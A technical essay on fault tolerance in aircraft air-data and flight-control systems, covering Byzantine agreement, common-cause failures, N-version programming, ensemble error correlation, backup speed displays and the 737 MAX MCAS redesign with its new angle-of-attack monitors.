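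Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out when computers can reach agreement despite such faults. They described the problem as generals trying to agree on a plan while traitors send conflicting messages. For a sensor and the computers that use it, a solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All working computers use the same value.
2. If the sensor is working, they use the value it sent.

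With one sensor and two computers, A and B, no method can meet both conditions if any one of the three may be faulty. Suppose the sensor works and sends 2° to both, but B is faulty and reports to A that it received 20°. Condition 2 requires A to use 2°. Now suppose that B works and the sensor is faulty, sending 2° to A and 20° to B. A receives the same messages as before, so it must again use 2°. By the same argument, B must use 20°, which breaks condition 1.

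More generally, handling m arbitrary faults takes at least 3m + 1 units, counting the sensor as one of them. If 3m units were enough, engineers could divide them into three groups of m and run each group on one machine. That would give a three-machine system able to handle one faulty machine, which is impossible.

Four units are enough for one fault. The sensor sends its value to three computers, each computer passes on what it received to the other two, and all three take the median:

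- If the sensor is faulty and sends 2°, 9° and 20°, every computer ends up with all three values and uses 9°.
- If one computer is faulty, each of the other two has 2° from the sensor and 2° from the other working computer, so it uses 2° whatever the faulty one sends.

Tolerating two faults requires seven units and another round of messages. Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues point out in *IGOR* that agreeing on sensor data before every calculation adds a delay that makes control less precise. RVS suggests that practical solutions are unlikely to be complete, because complete ones use so much computing power.

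Signed messages remove the 3m + 1 requirement. If A receives both "2°" and "20°" with a signature that only the sensor can produce, A can tell that the sensor is at fault. B receives the same pair, so both can apply the same rule and agree.

Computers can agree on a wrong value. If a faulty sensor sends 20° to every computer, they will all agree on 20°. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend using several sensors for any important input, and a method of agreement for each sensor.

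### Byzantine faults in real systems

Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* defines a Byzantine fault as one that looks different to different observers. Such a fault occurred on 13 May 2008, during fuelling of a Space Shuttle for mission STS-124. One of the shuttle's four main computers disagreed with the other three, and three seconds later a second did too. During troubleshooting the remaining two also disagreed, so no two computers matched.

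A cracked diode in a unit that sent data to the four computers had weakened some of the electrical pulses. None of the computers was faulty, but their receivers differed in how well they detected weak pulses, so each computer recorded a different set of messages. NASA notes that four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, but the software that managed the redundancy had not been designed correctly for it.

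Timing can cause the same problem. In radiation tests of TTP/C, a data network for vehicles and aircraft, a damaged chip sent messages slightly early. Chips with fast clocks accepted them and those with slow clocks rejected them, which split the network into two groups that stopped communicating with each other.

Airliners have had such faults too. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) describes incidents on a fly-by-wire aircraft type that, according to RVS, almost led to the type being grounded. In a later case, all three primary flight control computers on an A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei. The spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers did not work, and the aircraft stopped 30 ft before the end of the runway. The investigators found that the two channels in each computer had disagreed because they sampled their inputs at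 different times.

*A real-world Byzantine failure* (Driscoll, 2021), a mailing-list post, treats this as a Byzantine failure and argues that the recommended fixes made a repeat less likely without removing the cause. Driscoll says the Boeing 777's cockpit system fully covers Byzantine faults but its flight controls do not. The flight-control designers learned of the problem too late, when the data network had too little spare capacity for a full exchange of messages, so they used a method similar to signed messages, which gives less provable protection.

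### The effect of shared causes

Suppose each of three sensors fails with probability p = 10⁻⁵ per hour, independently of the others. The chance that two or more fail in the same hour, which would defeat the median, is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is within the limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that affects several sensors, such as water from a single rinse. The risk from these shared causes is

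0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

which is over 300 times higher and far outside the limit. To stay within one in a billion, less than about 0.007% of failures could be shared.

Adding sensors hardly reduces the total risk, because the risk of a failure that affects all of them stays at 10⁻⁷. With five sensors, three must fail to corrupt the median, so the independent risk drops to about 10⁻¹⁴. Making each sensor ten times more reliable cuts the independent risk by a factor of 100 but the shared risk by only 10. It is usually more effective to reduce the fraction of failures that share a cause, for example by using sensors that differ in design or rely on different physics.

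The calculation also assumes that somebody quickly repairs a failed sensor. If a failure goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the chance that one of the other two sensors fails in that time is 2%. First failures occur at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the risk of losing two independent sensors rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, use the same rates for three separately written programs. They point out that if the programs failed together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it. The expected number of joint failures per test is 0.09, so about 92% of such tests would end without one. Engineers could then wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

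### Do independently written programs fail independently?

In N-version programming, several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the versions vote on the output. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes, as does the separately written software in the A330's two channels.

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

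The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that these programs failed independently.

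About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180°, as well as when it is zero. Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because they always involved programs from both universities.

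*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that voting still helped: groups of three programs had an average failure rate of 0.004%, about 18 times better than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%, an improvement of more than 600 times.

The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment used a small problem, a casual development process and too little testing. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

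Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also argued that the UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, leaving the programmers little room to differ. A NASA experiment led by David Eckhardt, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used methods close to UCLA's for 20 programs. According to the reply, it also found that the programs did not fail independently.

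The critics had a point about scale, since the programs had at most about 1,000 lines and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their result to the problem they had tested. But the critics offered no measurements showing that a stricter process makes failures independent, and a safety case that assumes independence needs such evidence. Even perfect programmers would share any mistake in the specification, as both channels did on Qantas 72.

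### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers can't replace the argument about independence with tests of the finished system, because the tests would take too long. Butler and Finelli calculated the time needed for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with ten copies running continuously, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

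Failure-free testing has a similar limit. If a system runs for T hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/T. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take about 3 billion failure-free hours, over 100 times what the A330 and A340 fleet had flown by 2011.

Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli looked at six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers corrected them, and assumed the trend would continue. Finding the last bug that mattered would have taken 19 to 66 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal operation.

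Designers also can't rely on experience to tell whether a failure is rare enough. Driscoll estimates that a designer halfway through a career has had less than 5,000 hours of hands-on contact with working systems. A failure the designer has never seen could still be thousands of times more frequent than the rules allow.

Butler and Finelli's argument applies to statistical evidence and does not rule out other kinds. Engineers can prove that a median rule meets its specification, or analyse what each component failure would do, but these methods depend on a precise specification and the right list of possible faults.

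### Ensembles of learned models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several learned models by averaging or voting. Engineers often train the models on the same data, varying only the random starting values or the order of the examples. An ensemble resembles N-version programming, and its benefit again depends on how closely the models' errors are related.

If each of M models has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

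σ · √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M )

Suppose each model estimates airspeed with a typical error of 10 knots. If the errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the typical error to 4.5 knots, and averaging 100 reduces it to 1 knot. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, averaging five models reduces it to 7.7 knots and averaging 100 reduces it to 7.1 knots, so the extra 95 models reduce the error by only 0.6 knots.

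Correlation also makes disagreement between the models a poor warning of error. The typical spread among their outputs is σ · √(1 − ρ), so at a correlation of 0.99 the models differ by only about 1 knot while their shared error is still about 10 knots.

Corrupted inputs are an extreme case. If five networks estimate airspeed using the same angle-of-attack vane and it freezes at 3°, all five receive the false angle and may agree closely on a speed that would be right if the angle really were 3°. Training more networks would not help, but using different vanes for different networks, or leaving the vane out of one network's inputs, could reveal the fault.

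Models trained on the same flights may also share weaknesses where the training data has few examples. Knight and Leveson suggested that different programmers make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Their experiment measured human programmers, so this is only an analogy, and the correlation between models has to be measured for each task.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with N-version programming, in which many versions of a program are written from one specification, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Cost was a major obstacle to this approach, but lowering it does not make the versions independent. If one language model writes every version, it could repeat a misunderstanding in each.

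Engineers can use Knight and Leveson's method to test whether the errors of models in an ensemble are strongly correlated. Suppose three models are each wrong on one input in 1,000. If their errors were independent, two or more would be wrong together on about 0.09 of 30,000 test inputs. If a tenth of each model's errors were common to all three, this would happen on about three inputs. A test of that size is practical, provided the inputs include realistic sensor faults, but it could not show that joint errors are as rare as one in a billion.

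## What the aircraft falls back on when air data are rejected

When the flight control computers reject the air data, they have to keep working with whatever data remain, because an aircraft's flight controls can't stop in mid-air. They usually revert to a simpler control law, which leaves more of the flying to the pilots. The pilots then need a substitute for the missing airspeed.

### What each Airbus law keeps

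Airbus divides alternate law into two levels, which SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* describes for the A330. In the table below, load factor is lift divided by weight, so it equals 1 in steady level flight.

| Law | Remaining protections | Data failures that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor, pitch attitude, bank angle, high angle of attack, high speed | None |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor and bank angle, plus weaker functions against low and high speed | One ADR |
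| Alternate 2 | Load factor, sometimes with the weaker speed functions | Two ADRs or two inertial units |
| Direct | None | All three inertial units |

Some mechanical failures, such as the loss of both engines, can also cause a reversion.

Losing one ADR probably does not always lead to alternate 1. Lufthansa 1829, an A321, stayed in normal law after its computers rejected ADR 3. On the A330, the computers continue with the other two ADRs, according to the ATSB's *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022). If the airspeeds from those two then differ by more than 16 knots for one second, the computers reject both, leaving only load factor protection and a stall warning. The autopilot and autothrust also disconnect because they need two valid ADRs.

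High angle-of-attack protection depends on the angle-of-attack vanes and also on Mach number, because its thresholds vary with Mach. High-speed protection depends on airspeed. The limits on load factor, pitch and bank rely mainly on accelerometers and gyroscopes, but alternate 2 law drops the pitch and bank limits even when only air data have failed, so it removes more protection than the loss of air data requires.

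### Boeing's modes

The Boeing 777 and 787 have three modes, called normal, secondary and direct. In all of them the pilot has more authority than in Airbus's normal law. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, distinguishes envelope protection, which deters a pilot from exceeding a limit, from envelope limiting, which prevents it. The 777 uses only protection. If a pilot banks too steeply, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can overpower it.

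In the 777's secondary mode, the primary flight computers still command the control surfaces but use simpler calculations. The autopilot and envelope protection are off, and the elevators and rudder are more sensitive at some speeds. The aircraft enters this mode if it loses all air data from both its ADIRU and its standby unit. In direct mode, the pilots' commands bypass the primary flight computers. The aircraft enters this mode automatically if all three computers fail, and the crew can also select it with a switch.

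The 787's flight controls could revert to secondary mode after a very short loss of airspeed data. On 21 December 2015, a Jetstar 787 with 302 people on board flew into ice crystals at 40,000 ft, north of Darwin. According to the ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications, Boeing 787-8, VH-VKE* (2017), ice affected all three pitot systems and the airspeed readings were erratic for about 17 seconds. Twice, the voted airspeed dropped so low that the computers treated it as missing, each time for more than a tenth of a second. Within five seconds of the first airspeed divergence, the autopilot had disconnected and the controls were in secondary mode.

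The airspeed soon recovered, but secondary mode had latched, so the aircraft could not return to normal mode until it landed. The crew diverted to Darwin because they would have had to fly by hand for the remaining four hours to Singapore.

On another 787, in March 2014, the controls had reverted after the airspeed reading fell below 30 knots for only a quarter of a second. That crew restored normal mode four minutes later by switching the primary flight computers off and on. After the Jetstar flight, Boeing increased how long airspeed must be missing before the controls revert.

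### Tables of pitch and thrust

The oldest substitute for airspeed is a printed table of pitch angles and thrust settings. In steady flight at a given weight, altitude and flap setting, a particular pitch angle and thrust produce a particular speed. Inertial sensors measure pitch, and pilots can set thrust by the engines' fan speed, so a blocked pitot probe affects neither.

If the flight is in immediate danger, A330 pilots start with values they have memorised. Shortly after takeoff they set 15° of pitch and full takeoff thrust. Higher up they use climb thrust, with 10° of pitch below 10,000 ft and 5° above it. These settings are meant to keep the aircraft safe only briefly, so the pilots then level off and look up more exact values.

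The pitch and thrust table helps only if the pilots know the weight and configuration, and it takes time to use. It also assumes steady flight, so in an aircraft that is already stalled and sinking, the pitch and thrust can match the table while the angle of attack is far too high.

Pilots using the table also need a working stall warning. In *Unreliable Speed*, a 2007 article in Airbus's safety magazine, Barthe explains that crews had to switch off two ADRs but keep one on. On those aircraft, the stall warning received angle-of-attack data through the ADRs, so switching off all three would have disabled it.

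### Estimating speed from lift

The lift relation can provide an actual speed. With load factor n included, it becomes

V = √( 2nW / (ρS·C_L(α)) )

The computer takes α from the vanes, n from the accelerometers and W from the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. Suppose an A330 with a 360 m² wing is in steady level flight, and its C_L rises by 0.096 for each degree of α above the zero-lift angle. Flaps and Mach number change that slope in practice, but using the same value in both cases keeps the comparison simple.

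| | Cruise at 35,000 ft | Approach near sea level |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 205.5 t | 180 t |
| Air density | 0.380 kg/m³ | 1.225 kg/m³ |
| Angle above zero lift | 5.4° | 16° |
| Lift coefficient | 0.52 | 1.54 |
| True airspeed from the formula | 463 kt | 140 kt |
| Displayed airspeed | 272 kt | 140 kt |
| Error if the vane reads 1° too high | 22 kt too low | 4 kt too low |
| Error if the vane reads 1° too low | 29 kt too high | 5 kt too high |

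The errors are for displayed airspeed, on the assumption that it changes in proportion to true airspeed.

The errors are larger in cruise, and the margin before the stall warning is smaller. At Mach 0.8 the A330's stall warning sounds only about 1.5° above the normal angle of attack. If the vane reads 1° too low and the pilot slows until the estimated airspeed is 272 knots, the aircraft loses two-thirds of that margin.

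Errors in the other inputs matter less. Overstating the weight by 5% raises the estimate by about 7 knots in cruise and 3 to 4 knots on approach. Ignoring load factor in a 30° banked turn, where n is 1.15, would make the cruise estimate about 19 knots too low.

Displayed airspeed is also less sensitive to air density than true airspeed, because it is based on the density at sea level. Using that value, 1.225 kg/m³, in the cruise calculation gives 258 knots. The remaining 14 knots come from an altitude-dependent correction for the compression of air.

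### The Backup Speed Scale

Airbus's first automatic substitute, the Backup Speed Scale, replaces the airspeed display with coloured bands driven by angle of attack, without calculating a speed. A high angle means the aircraft is too slow and a low angle means it is too fast, so the pilot adjusts pitch and thrust to stay in the green band between them. The system can set the slow end of the scale without knowing the aircraft's weight, because at a given flap setting and Mach number the wing stalls at about the same angle whether the aircraft is heavy or light.

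An Airbus vice-president told FlightGlobal that the company developed the backup speed scale after A330s and A340s had unreliable airspeed and could not isolate the faulty source. The crew activates the scale by switching off all three ADRs. Barthe explains that Airbus routed the vane angle through the inertial part of each ADIRU so that the scale works with the ADRs off, which also keeps the stall warning working. In this state, altitude comes from GPS, and the crew must control cabin pressure by hand.

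The scale became standard on the A380. It became an option on the A330 and A340 in 2006 and on the A320 family in 2007. The ATSB cites a reported price of about €300,000 per aircraft in 2010.

Pilots using the Back Up Speed Scale must not use the speed brakes, because these change the relation between angle of attack and airspeed. They may use the scale only below 25,000 ft. Above that, they must leave one ADR on and use the pitch and thrust tables, according to a passage from Airbus's manual quoted in a pilots' forum thread, *The Airbus Back Up Speed Scale (BUSS)*. One reason for this limit may be that a small vane error has a large effect in cruise.

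The scale also depends on vanes that can freeze. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0189* (2018) warned that the scale could be wrong if two vanes iced up together on an A320-family aircraft. The scale was meant for severe icing that blocks pitot probes, so the same weather could disable both the airspeed reading and its backup. EASA required a new crew procedure but no change to the vanes or the scale. The FAA estimated that its equivalent order covered 1,180 aircraft in the United States.

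The best evidence that the scale helps comes from Malaysia Airlines 134, an A330 that took off from Brisbane on 18 July 2018 with covers still on all three pitot probes. The crew had no usable airspeed, so they climbed to 11,000 ft, circled, switched off the ADRs and landed using the scale and speed information from air traffic control. The ATSB concluded that the scale greatly reduced their workload compared with the tables.

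However, this was a favourable case. The covers blocked the pitot probes but left the vanes free, the weather was clear, and both pilots had used the scale in simulator training earlier that year. The ATSB also cites Air France 447 as showing the scale's value, but that example is less convincing because the aircraft lost reliable airspeed data at about 35,000 ft, where the crew would not have been allowed to use the scale.

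### Digital backup speed

Airbus's later system, offered since 2021, calculates an airspeed in knots from angle of attack, weight, load factor and flap setting, much as in the example above. It works at all altitudes and is accurate to within 15 knots, according to Airbus's *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, so the display puts a line through the last digit. In the worked example, a vane error of about 0.6° would produce a 15-knot error in cruise, while on approach it would take more than 3°.

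The crew can turn the backup speed display off again when the probes recover, which is useful because most pitot icing is temporary. The A350 switches automatically. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a function that finds the faulty source, removes it from the displays and, if every pitot reading is wrong, shows the backup speed.

The backup speed can also keep the autopilot working, which previously required two ADRs that agreed. On aircraft with the upgrade, the autopilot and autothrust now degrade in steps:

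| Air data still available | What the autopilot and autothrust can do |
|---|---|
| One ADR | Keep working, but without automatic landing |
| Digital backup speed only | Follow targets selected by the crew, but without automatic landing |
| Neither | Hold level flight and heading with flaps and gear up, while autothrust keeps the speed well inside its limits |

Many aircraft still lack the upgrade. In February 2026 Airbus gave figures of 31% for the A320 family and 11% for the A330, apparently the share of each fleet that had it. The A380 version was still in development.

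The digital speed also relies on vanes, which can share causes of error other than ice. EASA reported in *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0241* (2025) that Airbus drawings available from 2008 to 2024 gave incorrect data for refitting the plates on which A330 and A340 vanes sit. Workers who followed the drawings could have left a vane with an error that the aircraft would not detect. EASA was concerned that this could reduce control of the aircraft if another vane also had a problem. The same errors could affect the backup speed, and anyone who used the drawings for all three vanes could have repeated the mistake on each.

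Airbus says it can also derive airspeed from the engines, which are less sensitive to debris than pitot probes. This check would need neither pitot probes nor vanes, but it might not be independent of the weather. When the Jetstar 787 lost its airspeed data, its crew had already been ordered to avoid ice crystals because of the danger to the engines.

### The 787's synthetic airspeed

The 787 calculates a similar speed from angle of attack and inertial data. On the Jetstar flight, the voted airspeed fell far below this synthetic speed, and the mismatch triggered the message AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE and disconnected the autopilot. This plausibility check worked even though ice had affected all three pitot systems at once.

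It did not keep the aircraft in normal mode, because the reversion depended on the voted airspeed alone. It also did not always keep false speeds off the displays. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) describes three 787 flights on which the displayed airspeed suddenly dropped well below the actual airspeed. The pilots could see the false value before the aircraft detected the fault. On one flight, a pilot overrode the autopilot and pushed the nose down significantly. The FAA warned that abrupt control movements at high speed could exceed the aircraft's strength.

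The false airspeed could also make such movements easier. The 787 makes the control column lighter as airspeed falls, so a false drop lightens it while the aircraft is still flying fast. Boeing later limited how quickly the column can become lighter.

### Losing a protection or trusting false data

Critics of reversion can point out that it removes stall protection just as the autopilot disconnects and pilots have to fly by hand, often in bad weather and at an altitude where the margin to the stall is small. The loss can also seem unnecessary, because pitot icing usually clears within a minute or two and the vanes that measure angle of attack may be working throughout.

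Even with working vanes, stall protection can fail if the computers have the wrong Mach number. If ice caused them to calculate Mach 0.3 when the aircraft was flying at Mach 0.8, they would set the threshold for a much slower aircraft, and the protection could act too late to prevent a stall.

False data can also make a protection dangerous. The pilots of Qantas 72 had no control over pitch for nearly two seconds, and the pilots of Lufthansa 1829 had to pull back on the stick for almost an hour, until the flight controls reverted to alternate law. At a higher Mach number, even full back stick might not have kept the Lufthansa aircraft's nose up. Reversion is the better default when the computers cannot tell which data are right, because an aircraft without stall protection is still controllable and one whose protection is acting on false data may not be.

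Giving the choice to the crew is also risky, because they can mistake a correct protection for a false one. On 6 November 2018 a South African Airways A340-600 accelerated to Mach 0.89 over Switzerland, which set off an overspeed warning. According to AeroInside's *SAA A346 over Switzerland on Nov 6th 2018, overspeed, dual ADR failure*, the captain took over and raised the nose from 3.5° to 11°, which increased the load factor to 1.6. The first officer suspected a fault when he saw a quick rise in the speed for AlphaProt, the angle at which stall protection begins, and the crew switched off two ADRs.

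The display appears to have been right, because lift depends on speed and angle of attack. At a fixed weight and Mach number, the speed at which the wing reaches a given angle of attack rises with the square root of load factor, so at a load factor of 1.6 it would be 26% higher than in level flight. The Lufthansa pilots had seen a similar rise, but frozen vanes caused it. In what appears to be an account of the South African flight, Airbus' *Safety first #28* (2019) calls switching off the ADRs inappropriate.

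These flights cannot show how often reversion prevents an accident and how often it contributes to one, because nobody knows how the same crews would have fared under the other rule. The Jetstar flight does show one avoidable drawback of reversion, since 17 seconds of bad data removed the autopilot and envelope protection until landing.

Designers can reduce the conflict by keeping protections that do not need the rejected data. Airbus now offers a pitch limit in alternate law for flight with the flaps and landing gear up. The maximum pitch varies with altitude, and the limit applies even if the pilot keeps pulling back. It does not use the vanes, and it prevents the rapid loss of speed that results when the nose is raised too far. But an aircraft that is sinking fast could still stall with its nose below the limit.

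## The MCAS redesign and the new angle-of-attack monitors

Boeing kept MCAS when it redesigned the 737 MAX after the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes. US rules on how the control column feels near a stall still required MCAS or an equivalent, and Boeing had not proposed one. Instead, it changed the data MCAS uses and limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. The FAA accepted the changes in November 2020:

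| Change | Type | Failure it stops | Cost when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two vanes | Input check | A large error in one vane triggers MCAS | No MCAS or speed trim for the rest of the flight |
| Middle-value selection | Input check | Small oscillations in one vane reach MCAS | MCAS may respond late |
| One activation per high-angle event | Output limit | MCAS pushes the nose down repeatedly | No further help from MCAS while the angle stays high |
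| Cap on total stabiliser movement | Output limit | Several activations add up until the elevators cannot hold the nose up | No MCAS or speed trim for the rest of the flight |
| Comparison of the two computers | Output check | A faulty computer moves the stabiliser | No trim commands or autopilot from that computer |

Speed trim is an older 737 function that moves the stabiliser when the aircraft drifts from its trimmed speed, so that the pilot feels a push or pull on the column.

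### Checks on the angle of attack

Each flight control computer now reads both vanes. Once the flaps are up, it compares the two angles. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it switches MCAS off without determining which vane is wrong.

Boeing set the limit at 5.5° to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The errors in the accidents were far larger, at 21° on Lion Air 610 and at least 59° when the Ethiopian vane failed. The limit can be fairly tight because airliners rarely need MCAS. Boeing and the FAA also tested the aircraft's basic stall behaviour with MCAS and speed trim off, and found that it met the rules.

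If the two vanes agree to within 5.5°, the computer takes the median of the left angle, the right angle and its own previous result, which starts at zero. For example, if one vane reads a steady 3° while the other swings between 1° and 5°, the result settles at 3°.

This rule also prevents a small error in one vane from triggering MCAS early, though such an error can delay it. The result can rise only when both vanes read above it, so on the way up it follows the lower reading. Suppose MCAS activates at 10° and one vane reads 5° too high, which the comparison allows. The result follows the correct vane, and MCAS activates at the right angle. If the vane reads 5° too low instead, MCAS activates only when the true angle reaches 15°.

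MCAS can still run on a single vane in one case, when the other vane has an electrical fault. The faulty vane's ADIRU marks its angle invalid, and the flight control computers continue with the remaining vane, with nothing to compare it against. The pilots may not find out until they check for stored warnings during the descent. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent vane failure on the same flight extremely improbable. That assumption is reasonable for unrelated faults, but less so for causes such as ice or a flock of birds, which can affect both vanes.

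The FAA also addressed the miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air 610. The sensor's repair manual now requires a final independent check for a constant error. Before returning each MAX to service, airlines had to test both vanes with a fixture that holds each one at known angles.

### Limits on the output

In the original design, pilots reset MCAS whenever they used the electric trim switch, but now the switch only pauses it. MCAS can resume if the angle of attack is still high and rising, but during one high-angle event it cannot move the stabilizer more in total than a single activation would, which is at most 2.5°. It becomes available again only after the angle has fallen well below the activation threshold.

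The first activation on Ethiopian 302 used the full 2.5°. The new rule would have prevented the second activation, so the stabiliser would have stayed at 2.4 units instead of moving to 0.4.

The angle must also rise through the threshold after the flaps come up, so a vane stuck at a high angle since takeoff cannot trigger MCAS. The Lion Air vane still moved with the airflow, so its reading could have crossed the threshold. The comparison between vanes would have been the main protection on that flight.

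The computer also compares the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set limit, the computer disables MCAS and speed trim. Boeing chose this limit so that pilots can always keep the aircraft level by moving the column, without using the trim or cutout switches. The reference position resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold. Given the other changes, the FAA did not expect this limit ever to take effect.

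Output limits can protect against sensor errors that input checks miss. If both vanes froze at the same angle, as on Lufthansa 1829, comparing them would not reveal the fault. A change in Mach number might then move the MCAS threshold below the frozen reading. MCAS would push the nose down once, by no more than 2.5°, and stop. The limit does not interfere with MCAS's normal function, which never needs a larger movement. A limit would be harder to set for a function that sometimes needs full control, because it would also block correct commands.

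### Cross-checking the two computers

Boeing and the FAA also found that a fault in a flight control computer's processor or memory could make the computer move the stabiliser even when the vanes were working, and the pilots would have had to respond quickly. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), they found this problem during certification tests in an engineering simulator. The board, made up of experts who had not worked on the original certification, used the same kind of simulator to evaluate the new monitors' thresholds.

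Each computer now calculates the trim command itself and compares it with the commands that both computers send. If the other computer's commands differ for a total of one second, the first computer takes over and blocks them. At the MCAS rate of 0.27° per second, a faulty computer could move the stabiliser by only about 0.3° before the other one blocked its commands. The autopilot on the faulty side disconnects if it is on. After landing, a warning light comes on, and the crew must not take off again until the fault has been dealt with.

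This comparison cannot detect a false angle of attack, because the standby computer uses the same data, by design, as the one in control. Both would calculate the same wrong command, as both channels did on Qantas 72. However, sharing the data reduces false alarms. In one of Boeing's flight tests, the warning light came on only because the two computers had received different inputs, so Boeing aligned their inputs more closely. Boeing then had to add another monitor, because the standby computer now relied on an elevator signal from the computer it was checking.

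### Why Europe and Canada wanted more

The 2020 changes stop a false angle-of-attack reading from moving the stabiliser, but the reading can still corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays and set off the stick shaker. The shaker could run until landing, as it did on the flight before the Lion Air crash. The AOA DISAGREE message now works on every MAX, but it does not show which vane is faulty. When it appears, the pilots have to work through the unreliable-airspeed checklist while the column shakes.

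The FAA concluded that safe flight no longer depended on how quickly pilots completed a checklist. EASA and Transport Canada also supported the aircraft's return, but on condition that Boeing made further changes:

- **EASA** required a third source of angle-of-attack data, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*. A third source could help identify the faulty vane, which two readings alone cannot do.
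- **Transport Canada** required a way to turn off a false stick shaker. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that the regulator thought the constant noise and vibration affected pilots' ability to keep flying safely.

KNKT's point that the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel supports the Canadian argument. EASA's proposed directive (2020) included coloured caps for the shaker's circuit breakers as an interim measure, presumably so that pilots could find and pull them quickly.

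### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

Boeing did not add a third vane. It added five software monitors to the existing air data system to test whether each vane behaves as physics requires. Boeing describes three of them:

- **At takeoff**, the vane should briefly swing to a high angle as the nose comes up.
- **After takeoff**, once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should read close to zero.
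- **After a strike**, a vane hit by a bird or another object can swing to a very high angle and lose its heating current.

The takeoff test works because the aircraft is still moving horizontally when its nose first rises, so the angle of attack rises with the pitch. Once the aircraft is climbing, the angle of attack is its pitch minus its climb angle. For example, if the nose is at 15° and the aircraft is climbing at 9°, the angle of attack is 6°.

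The test after takeoff follows from the lift relation. A 62.3-tonne 737 MAX needs a lift coefficient of about 1.3 at 150 knots but only 0.38 at 280 knots, so its angle of attack must fall as it accelerates. A vane that reads 21° too high, like the one on Lion Air 610, would fail this test. It could pass the takeoff test, though, because a miscalibrated vane still swings upward.

The strike test closely matches the sudden jump and heating change recorded on Ethiopian 302. None of the three tests clearly covers vanes that work at takeoff but freeze during the climb, as happened on Lufthansa 1829, though one of the other two monitors might cover them.

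These tests are plausibility checks that compare each vane with the aircraft's motion, whatever the other vane reads. This avoids the main weakness of comparing two vanes, because the system can identify the faulty one and can reject both if both are wrong. The 2026 draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report*, which sets pilot training, lists separate AOA FAIL alerts for the left vane, the right vane and both together.

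The three monitors that Boeing describes check for particular behaviour at particular moments, so "third source" may be a generous description of them. A computer that continuously estimated the angle of attack from other measurements could, by contrast, check the vanes throughout the flight.

A monitor can do harm if it wrongly rejects a good vane. When it detects a fault, the software blocks the vane's data or replaces them with a default value. A default can keep a false angle from distorting the airspeed, but it contains no information about a real stall. If the flight control computers treat a blocked vane like one with an electrical fault, MCAS would also keep running on the other vane alone.

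If all five monitors fail to detect a false angle-of-attack reading, the pilots can pull a switch to silence the stick shaker and use another to silence the overspeed warning. They could silence a correct warning by mistake, but a message on the flight display shows when they have switched a warning off.

### How strong the evidence is

Boeing tested the system in the laboratory and in a simulator, then inserted simulated faults during flights. Its test pilot Bill Quashnock said that the monitors detected the fault every time and gave the correct alerts. Unlike a calculation, these flights tested the whole installed system in real air. But Boeing's engineers chose the faults, as Airbus's engineers had when they tested the filter that later failed on Qantas 72, so the flights provide little evidence of how the system would handle faults nobody thought of.

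Boeing also searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation. It says that it found every angle-of-attack sensor failure in them, and that at least one of the new monitors would have caught each failure. This evidence is useful because the faults were real, but it has several weaknesses.

The engineers designed the monitors with failures like these in mind. If they also tested the system on the same cases, the test would overstate how well it works, as happens when a learned model is tested on its own training data. A stronger test would use failures that the designers had not seen. The search of the records could also have missed some failures, such as a small constant error or two vanes frozen at similar angles, and these may be hard for the monitors to detect too.

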